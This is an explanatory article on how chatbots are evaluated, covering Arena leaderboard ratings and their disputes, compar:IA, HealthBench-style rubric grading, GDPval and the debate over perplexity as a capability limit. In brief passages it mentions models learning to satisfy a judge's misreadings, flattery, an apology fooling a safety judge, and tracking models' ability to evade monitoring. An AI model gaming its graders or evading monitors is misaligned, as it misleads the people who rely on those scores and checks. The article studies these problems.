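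Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a site where visitors compare answers from AI models. They had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those same answers. Calculating that figure required human verdicts to compare with those of the AI judges.

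### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt and reads two answers, marked only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after this vote. The site chooses the pair, and it changes how often each model appears as models come and go, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards.

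Ranking models by their plain win rates would be unfair, since a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each model a rating, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning, from 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)). A 17-point lead gives only a 52% chance. Reward models use the same formula, but they score each answer instead of each model, and on a different scale.

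*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates the ratings by logistic regression, which finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models' ratings can be compared even if voters never compared the models directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. This would be wrong if C were strong on exactly the prompts where A is weak.

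Ratings are only relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating can't show whether even the best model is good enough for a task. The formula also treats a tie between two good answers the same as a tie between two bad ones.

A rating's margin of error shrinks as votes accumulate. Against equally strong opponents whose ratings are well known, 1,000 votes give a 95% margin of roughly ±22 points, and 10,000 votes give about ±7. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so a new model's ten-point lead may be due to chance.

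### Style control

Voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, as many AI judges do. Arena's correction adds style to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ( r_A − r_B + b₁ × length difference + b₂ × difference in headings + b₃ × difference in bold text + b₄ × difference in lists )

Here r is the rating divided by about 174, which converts it to the scale of σ. The regression estimates the ratings and the b values together from all the votes. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using Bradley–Terry.

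If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, it leads by 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer and the length term contributes 0.2 to its log-odds of winning, its lead falls to 36 points after adjustment, which gives it a 55% chance of winning against an answer in the same style.

The Arena team introduced the method in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) and found that length had a much larger effect than any of the formatting features. The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, down the ranking and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up.

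Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control can take away credit for longer answers that are more useful. It can also correct only for features that someone has measured, and a friendly or confident tone is harder to measure than the number of headings.

### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Voters had seen "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customized to appeal to human preferences. Meta released a different version for download.

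The site's operator said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

According to Surge AI, which sells human labelling and competes with Arena, the experimental version responded to the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but didn't answer it. The model probably had no access to a clock, but it could have explained that in one sentence.

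The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not account for all thirty places. Still, the episode shows that a company can tune a model for voters and that a high rating may belong to a model the public can't use.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its models to Arena, and others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The team combined data on two million comparisons and 243 models.

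Their best-known finding concerns private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and release only the version they preferred. The researchers collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced 27 such versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

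Picking the highest of several ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each version gets 1,000 votes, the random error in its rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a company enters ten identical copies, the highest rating will average about 17 points above the model's true rating.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

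Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that keeps only its best score is exploiting that noise.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena itself estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrive.

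Arena's figure is close to what random error alone would produce, so it probably leaves out real differences between variants. New votes correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage from choosing the version voters like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will adapt to Arena's voters without improving their models more generally. Both can be true, depending on how closely the voters' tastes match what other users need.

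### Unequal access to data

Companies that serve their own models to Arena see every prompt that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of comparisons. The highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

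Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open." The paper assigns 8.9% to models with fully open code and data, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training models on different mixtures while holding the total amount of data constant. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters. Still, Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, so the experiment is decent evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena prompts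 in particular.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47. This can distort ratings as well as access to data. If visitors ask more programming questions after a model has left, its rating still reflects the older mix of prompts, and it shares fewer opponents with newer models.

### What Arena changed

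The paper made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in its April 2026 version, follows some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | No. Arena gives private results only to the model's developer, which can also withdraw the model during testing |
| Set a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Every developer may test several, if Arena has the capacity |
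| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Partly. Public models usually appear equally often, but new and leading ones can appear more |
| List all retired models | Yes, since June 2025 |

In response to the Llama 4 episode, Arena also requires developers who want a public score for a model before its general release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Scores that include votes from private testing remain "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

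These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and substituted models. They do less about unequal access to data, because Arena still shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models. In Singh and colleagues' trial, testing three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings, but this doesn't give the other developers more data.

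### Who owns Arena, and what outsiders can check

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists Google, Microsoft and the investment firm a16z among its sponsors. Since 2025 Arena has been a private company, Arena Intelligence, founded by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, according to the investment database Preqin.

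Felicis and the University of California's investment office led the company's $150 million Series A round. In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. Constantin reports that its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026. The company earns this revenue by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

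None of the evidence here shows that a payment has changed a rating. But Arena has a commercial reason to keep large developers satisfied, so outsiders need to be able to check its work.

Outsiders can check part of Arena's ranking. Arena has published the software that computes its ratings and, since April 2026, the full history of its leaderboards, but it has not committed to releasing all the votes. In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, promised to share 20% of them periodically, including the prompts and answers. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises only "portions" of the data. Outsiders can therefore rerun the method on a sample, but they can't recompute the current ranking from all the votes. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argued in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* for releasing all the data, which would also give all developers the same data to train on.

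In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on human preferences to generate votes on new models until enough visitors have voted. Arena clearly labels the resulting scores, and they are useful when a developer wants a result within an hour. But until the human votes arrive, these scores have the same problems as those from any other AI judge.

### The French government's arena

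compar:IA, a public arena run by France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, has no commercial ties to the models it ranks. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe how it works. Visitors compare two anonymous models, as on Arena, and then see the models' names with an estimate of the energy each one used. The service is free and sells nothing. Google, Microsoft and other companies donated computing credits in the early stages, but the service now pays for its own use of the models.

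compar:IA opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, about 89% of them in French. Its home page has shown a lower total of 226,277 votes, perhaps because the larger figure includes reactions to individual messages.

The project publishes conversations, votes and reactions as three open datasets, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data. The licence lets anyone reuse the data, but developers may not train on answers from proprietary models or some open-weight ones. Researchers can still analyse those answers, so they can check the ranking against nearly all the votes, which is an advantage over Arena.

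The ranking has existed since November 2025. The team built it with PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, and updates it weekly. It also uses Bradley–Terry, but combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages. Termignon and colleagues describe the ranking's positions as indicative and its purpose as mainly educational.

compar:IA is publicly owned, but its voters aren't necessarily representative of the French population. It doesn't require an account or record age, occupation or education, so nobody can reweight the votes to match that population. Schools and universities use it heavily, and Pix, a national digital-skills platform, expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. An influx that large could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

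Technical differences can affect the ranking too. Open-weight models at first ran without the background instructions that proprietary models usually have, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Some hosting companies may run compressed copies of a model without saying so.

The service is now expanding to three pilot countries, Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark. The target is tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each new language. That would give smaller languages far more preference data than they have now, though probably not enough to tell closely matched models apart.

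### Whose preferences the votes measure

An arena measures which answers its visitors prefer on prompts they choose, and they usually vote soon after reading. The votes are useful evidence about everyday conversation but weaker evidence about medicine, law or office work, partly because people avoid typing confidential material into a public site. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that visitors write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks.

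A single ranking also hides disagreement between users, as *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer model A's short answers and 40% always prefer model B's long ones. A would lead by 70 rating points, but B would still be the better choice for the 40% who prefer long answers. More votes would make the estimate of A's lead more precise, but the ranking still wouldn't show that B suits those users better.

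Researchers can recruit a more balanced group instead of waiting for volunteers. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), including samples chosen to represent the British and American populations. For *HUMAINE* (2025), Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States and weighted the results to match census data. Opinions differed more by age than by any other characteristic they studied, and some models' ranks changed substantially between age groups.

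HUMAINE's participants called a tie in about 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. A representative sample can correct for who votes, but it doesn't help voters notice differences that are hard to see in a conversation.

Public votes may miss factual errors, because few visitors are likely to look up every claim before voting, and a confident mistake can be more attractive than a cautious correct answer. People may also vote for flattery, or for advice that pleases them without helping them.

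In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that takes accuracy into account. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, its system extracts the claims from an answer that can be checked on the web, then tests each one with several verifiers. By default, the results count for 25% of the score and human votes for the rest. Arena has labelled more than two million claims this way, from roughly 170,000 comparisons. Arena chose the 25% weight itself, as a compromise between punishing false claims and respecting what voters like, so the ranking depends partly on that choice.

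### When human labellers use AI

Paid labellers can follow detailed instructions and spend longer on each answer than volunteers, but they have a financial reason to let a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text. In a later experiment, asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate from about 30% to about 15%.

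These figures are three years old and come from a writing task. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, so fewer people may use AI for it. But chatbots are now much better and more widely used, and many labelling projects ask for written reasons as well as a choice.

Even moderate use of AI by voters would make AI judges look better than they are. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons, but 30% of the "human" labels are copies of that judge's verdicts. The measured agreement would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%. Copying would also weaken prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to measure and subtract a judge's error. If the same 30% of labels were copied, spread evenly over the sample, the correction would remove only 70% of the judge's bias.

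## How much can be graded by tests and expert rubrics instead?

A program can grade an answer without a judge when the task has a checkable result, such as working code or a required format. Most requests for advice or explanation have no such result. For these, experts can list in advance what a good answer should contain, but a judge, usually a language model, still has to check each answer against the list. In medicine, where the evidence on this method is best, language models apply physicians' criteria nearly as well as another physician would, but two physicians disagree on about a quarter of the verdicts.

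### What a program can check

A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the correct one. A test for a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. Neat formatting or a confident tone can't change the result. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. Code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard to read, or solve a different problem from the one the user had.

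IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, applies the same idea to instructions about form. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a short program can verify, such as writing at least 400 words, using a keyword three times or avoiding commas. The score is either the share of instructions the model follows or, more strictly, the share of prompts on which it follows every instruction.

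If a prompt asks for handwriting advice in exactly three bullet points, IFEval passes an answer that gives "buy a better pen" as all three and fails a sensible week of exercises in four. Following the format is part of being helpful, since the user presumably wants three points. But IFEval can't check whether the advice is true, suits the person or leaves out something important.

Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can measure. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

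### From a medical answer to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers that have no single correct version. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote the criteria. Each one describes something an answer should or shouldn't do and has a positive or negative point value, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score for one answer is

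score = (points for all the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points)

In a hypothetical example, a parent writes to a chatbot that a one-year-old has had a fever since last night and isn't drinking much. The chatbot's reply is to call a doctor today, give paracetamol dosed by weight and "cool her down in the bath". The reply is clearly written but contains no questions.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
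|---|---|---|
| Advises contacting a doctor the same day | +8 | Yes |
| Asks about wet nappies and alertness | +5 | No |
| Gives correct advice on fever medicine | +4 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends a cold bath | −6 | Yes |

The answer gets 8 + 4 + 3 − 6 = 9 points out of a possible 20, or 45%.

A judge comparing two whole answers can prefer one for any reason. With this rubric, it has to give five yes-or-no verdicts, and a program adds up the points, so a general preference for headings or long answers has less effect on the score. Checking one criterion is also easier than writing the answer, which means a judge can save more human labels.

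The judge's decisions can still change the score. The chatbot didn't mention the temperature of the bath. If the judge decides that the advice doesn't count as recommending a cold bath, the score rises from 45% to 75%.

The physician also uses judgement in setting the points. If the physician had given the cold bath −10 instead of −6, the same answer would get 25%. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because its physicians chose the criteria and weights without explaining why one item should count more than another or linking the items to medical evidence.

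### How well the grader matches physicians

HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, which receives each criterion in a separate request. To test it, OpenAI used 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 answers. The measure was macro-F1, as in PRIMEAPE. For the "met" verdicts,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician mark as met, FP the number that only the grader marks as met, and FN the number that only the physician does. The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If the physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that marks all 100 as met agrees with the physician 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

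GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated health summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 of the rows and got 0.707, so the result is reproducible. But the physician verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. In the grading done for *Does the Citation Matter?* itself, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were each written for a single conversation, and OpenAI's test doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies such criteria.

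*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan, had two physicians mark every criterion for each case. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items whose wording was identical for both, a κ of 0.51. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. A single answer's score is therefore a rough estimate even when a physician marks it, though much of the difference evens out over thousands of conversations.

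On 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's data, the graders tested for *JHealthBench-L* had a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B choose the safer of two medical answers. It agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though both levels of agreement were low (κ = 0.311 and 0.306).

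Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also used Gemma instead of GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench responses. Other researchers will have to switch graders too once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1. The questions and criteria will remain available, but scores from a new grader may not be comparable with the old ones.

### What a rising HealthBench score can hide

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also show why no single test is enough. They trained six open models on medical questions and answers, and all six improved on HealthBench. The largest gains were mostly in completeness, while communication quality fell for four of the six. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions, four models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points.

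Longer answers accounted for part of the HealthBench gain. The score of Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, rose 9.9 points, from 39.4% to 49.3%, but the gain was 4.6 points after adjusting for length. About 70% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe something to include, so each extra paragraph is another chance to meet one. Some of those paragraphs are probably useful to patients, so the adjusted figure may be too low.

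Average scores can also hide dangerous answers. According to the 2025 survey, the best models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages, and the models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Several newer medical benchmarks keep HealthBench's basic design and its macro-F1 check, including *ClinConsensus* (2026) for Chinese and *LiveMedBench* (2026), which is designed to avoid questions that models saw in training. Standards for accepting an automated grader vary. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with three senior physicians on 159 items. The grader passes if it does no worse than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The interval rule is odd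 because a smaller and noisier sample makes it easier to pass.

*JHealthBench-L* has a sensible precaution against self-preference, reporting a model's rank under a second grader whenever the main one comes from the same developer.

### Cheaper judges, wrong in the same places

Marking every criterion separately takes many requests, so a cheaper judge would be useful. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared each of two "decision models" with fast, lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks that people had already marked. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The two tested were Jev, from TypeSafe, and Decider, an open-weight model from the search company Perplexity.

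The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On HealthBench, Jev matched the physicians' majority verdict on 77.1% of items, compared with 79.6% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 70.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The three language models repeated most of Jev's most confident mistakes despite its very different design, which may make it less useful as a partner for them. The researchers took the 84 graded-scale verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets. The language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% predicted from their usual rates of giving each answer. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

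Some of these errors are debatable, because the human raters also disagreed on most of the items that had more than one rater. But on all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. On learner essays, people put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that aren't in the written rubric. Decider was much closer to the raters on the essays, for reasons that are still unclear.

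The researchers saved money by letting a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to a language model. In tests with the cheaper language models, this approach scored at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge. Each company's more expensive model didn't solve the problem, since those models also repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

Decider's independence is also doubtful. Its training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the data, and the rest includes human labels from HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in the test. Decider matched 63.1% of the HelpSteer2 labels, ahead of every language model, but part of that lead may come from training on them. Giving the same mark to every answer would have matched 60.0%.

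### Rubrics written by AI and used for training

Experts are expensive, so some researchers have AI write the criteria as well. The *GAPS* pipeline searches medical guidelines and generates positive and negative criteria from them. Readers can trace each criterion to a source, which they can't do with HealthBench. The model still has to choose which recommendations matter for a particular patient, and a guideline may not fit the place where the patient lives.

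Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used AI to write medical training questions, and four clinicians reviewed the instructions for the AI. The clinicians narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be appropriate where resources are scarce, and removed wording that assumed an American setting. AI checkers are unlikely to replace this kind of review. When a clinician audited 60 items from the data and rejected 10, AI judges caught only 3 of the 6 factual errors and 1 of the 4 hallucinations. These numbers are very small, but the missed errors are the kind that matter most in a medical rubric.

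Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, as in the experiment described earlier in which gpt-oss-120b scored a small Llama model's answers. If most criteria give credit for including something, training favors longer answers that mention everything. The model can also learn to satisfy a judge's misreading of a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that grading the finished model with another company's judge might not reveal this, because the second judge would often misread the criterion too.

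### Blind comparison by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) still relies on overall judgements, but people who do the job make them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. A task might require a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, has released 220 of the tasks.

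Another expert in the same occupation grades a model's work by comparing it with a professional's, without labels showing which is which. The blinding isn't perfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts rated GPT-4o's work better than the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6%.

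Models have improved a great deal since those 2025 results. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work.

The experts' reasons show what program-checked tests miss. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy and following instructions. But a win rate counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic".

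This kind of grading is slow and expensive. An expert's first review of a task took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in total. If every review took that long, they would cost about $170,000 per model. Later reviews of the same task are probably faster, but the cost is still thousands of times the $10 to $20 for AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

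OpenAI therefore built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. That gap matters more than it would on a scale starting at zero, because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

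The automated grader also agreed less with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. Others have used AI judges on GDPval anyway. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy. Its dollar figures depend on one small proprietary judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which uses a rubric to compare a model's work with the expert's.

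### Perplexity, a measure without a judge

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. The text itself is the answer key, so no judge is necessary. (The measure has nothing to do with the search company.) If the model gives the actual tokens, or pieces of text, probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = [1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

For a text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss.

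On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers could use the metric as a common measure to compare models' capability and inform shared safety standards. He proposed that laboratories could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

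Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies because their models use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. If one model split a text into three tokens and another split it into six, and both gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, their perplexities would be 4 and 2, although they predicted the text equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

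Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarizes them:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit would stop the weaker model first.
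- It is easy to game. A company could change its training in a way that worsens the loss without making the model any weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

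Data from open-weight models support the objection about reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rise about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure that this also applies to proprietary models.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate. For example, on two questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.6 gets both right and has a perplexity of 1.67. A model that gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45 gets the second question wrong but has a lower perplexity of 1.50.

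Perplexity has a more basic problem as a measure of helpfulness. Pachocki proposes it as a measure of capability, and the figures he and Kaplan discuss come from models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. A developer could train two copies of the same pretrained model, one to give careful advice and the other to flatter its users, and both would have the same pretraining loss.

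## What counts as an aligned, helpful response?

Even an unbiased judge would need instructions about what to look for. People who want an "aligned" chatbot usually want it to be helpful, honest and unlikely to cause harm. Most requests allow a response to be all three, but some force a choice between them.

Suppose someone stopped taking antidepressants two weeks ago and feels fine, but their sister keeps worrying. They ask a chatbot to write her a message saying that their doctor approved, which isn't true. Here are three possible answers:

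- Answer A is the message they asked for, warm and convincing, with the false claim about the doctor.
- Answer B is an honest message asking the sister to trust their decision, with a note explaining why it leaves out the doctor.
- Answer C contains no message. It explains that stopping antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and urges them to call their doctor or a pharmacist.

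If labellers are told to choose the answer that best does what the user asked, A wins. If they are told to choose the most useful answer that doesn't help deceive anyone, B wins. If they are told to choose the answer least likely to lead to harm, C wins. All three instructions are reasonable, and a perfect judge would give a different label under each.

Scoring each quality separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, only postpones the choice. With these invented marks out of 5, the winner depends on the weights:

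| Answer | Does what the user asked | Honesty | Avoids harm | Plain average | Average with the first mark counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 3.75 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

More ratings would make the marks more precise, but they wouldn't show which weights are right. An honest message that included the medical warning would probably be better than any of the three, but a preference label can only compare the answers the rater was given.

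### Validity and reliability

Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. They ask whether a measure gives consistent results (reliability) and whether it captures what it is supposed to (construct validity). A program that scores answers by word count is perfectly reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of helpfulness.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI judges. It separates the everyday concept, such as helpfulness, from the exact definition researchers adopt, the scoring procedure and the scores. The three instructions about the antidepressant message are three definitions of one everyday concept. Judge bias arises only when a judge applies a definition.

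They also list seven components of construct validity. The last column here applies each one to chatbots:

| Component | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Scores look plausible | A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict look plausible |
| Content | The measure covers every relevant part of the quality | IFEval covers the format of advice but not its truth |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same quality | AlpacaEval's length-corrected ranking closely matches Chatbot Arena's |
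| Discriminant | Scores don't reflect some other quality | A model shouldn't gain on AlpacaEval just by writing more, as the baseline model did |
| Predictive | Scores predict related outcomes | Advice with higher scores should lead to better decisions |
| Hypothesis | Scores fit what researchers already know | A model should usually beat a much smaller version of itself |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Training on the scores shouldn't teach a model to flatter |

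Research on AI judges has focused mostly on their reliability and their agreement with human verdicts (convergent validity). Much less of it is about whether high-scoring answers help people.

### Four assumptions about AI judges

Chehbouni and colleagues examine four common reasons for using AI judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale easily and cost little.

An AI judge can only stand in for people if the human judgements are sound, and these are often inconsistent. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Researchers who later tested AI judges against those ratings often had the judges score one summary at a time, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and with different definitions of fluency. One prompt called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech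 disorder. A correlation between the human and AI scores is hard to interpret when the two groups had different instructions.

LLM judges often replace the criteria in the prompt with their own interpretation, or mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. They can explain their verdicts, but the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed didn't check whether the explanations reflected how the judges had reached those verdicts.

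Scaling up creates more opportunities for contamination, such as preference leakage, because developers now use models to write training data, label it and test the result. Judges that screen conversations for safety also rely heavily on superficial features. In one study, adding an apology to unsafe text could make a judge classify it as harmless.

The low price of an AI judge's verdict does not include energy use or the income that crowdworkers lose. Chehbouni and colleagues compare AI judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site that researchers also welcomed as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined.

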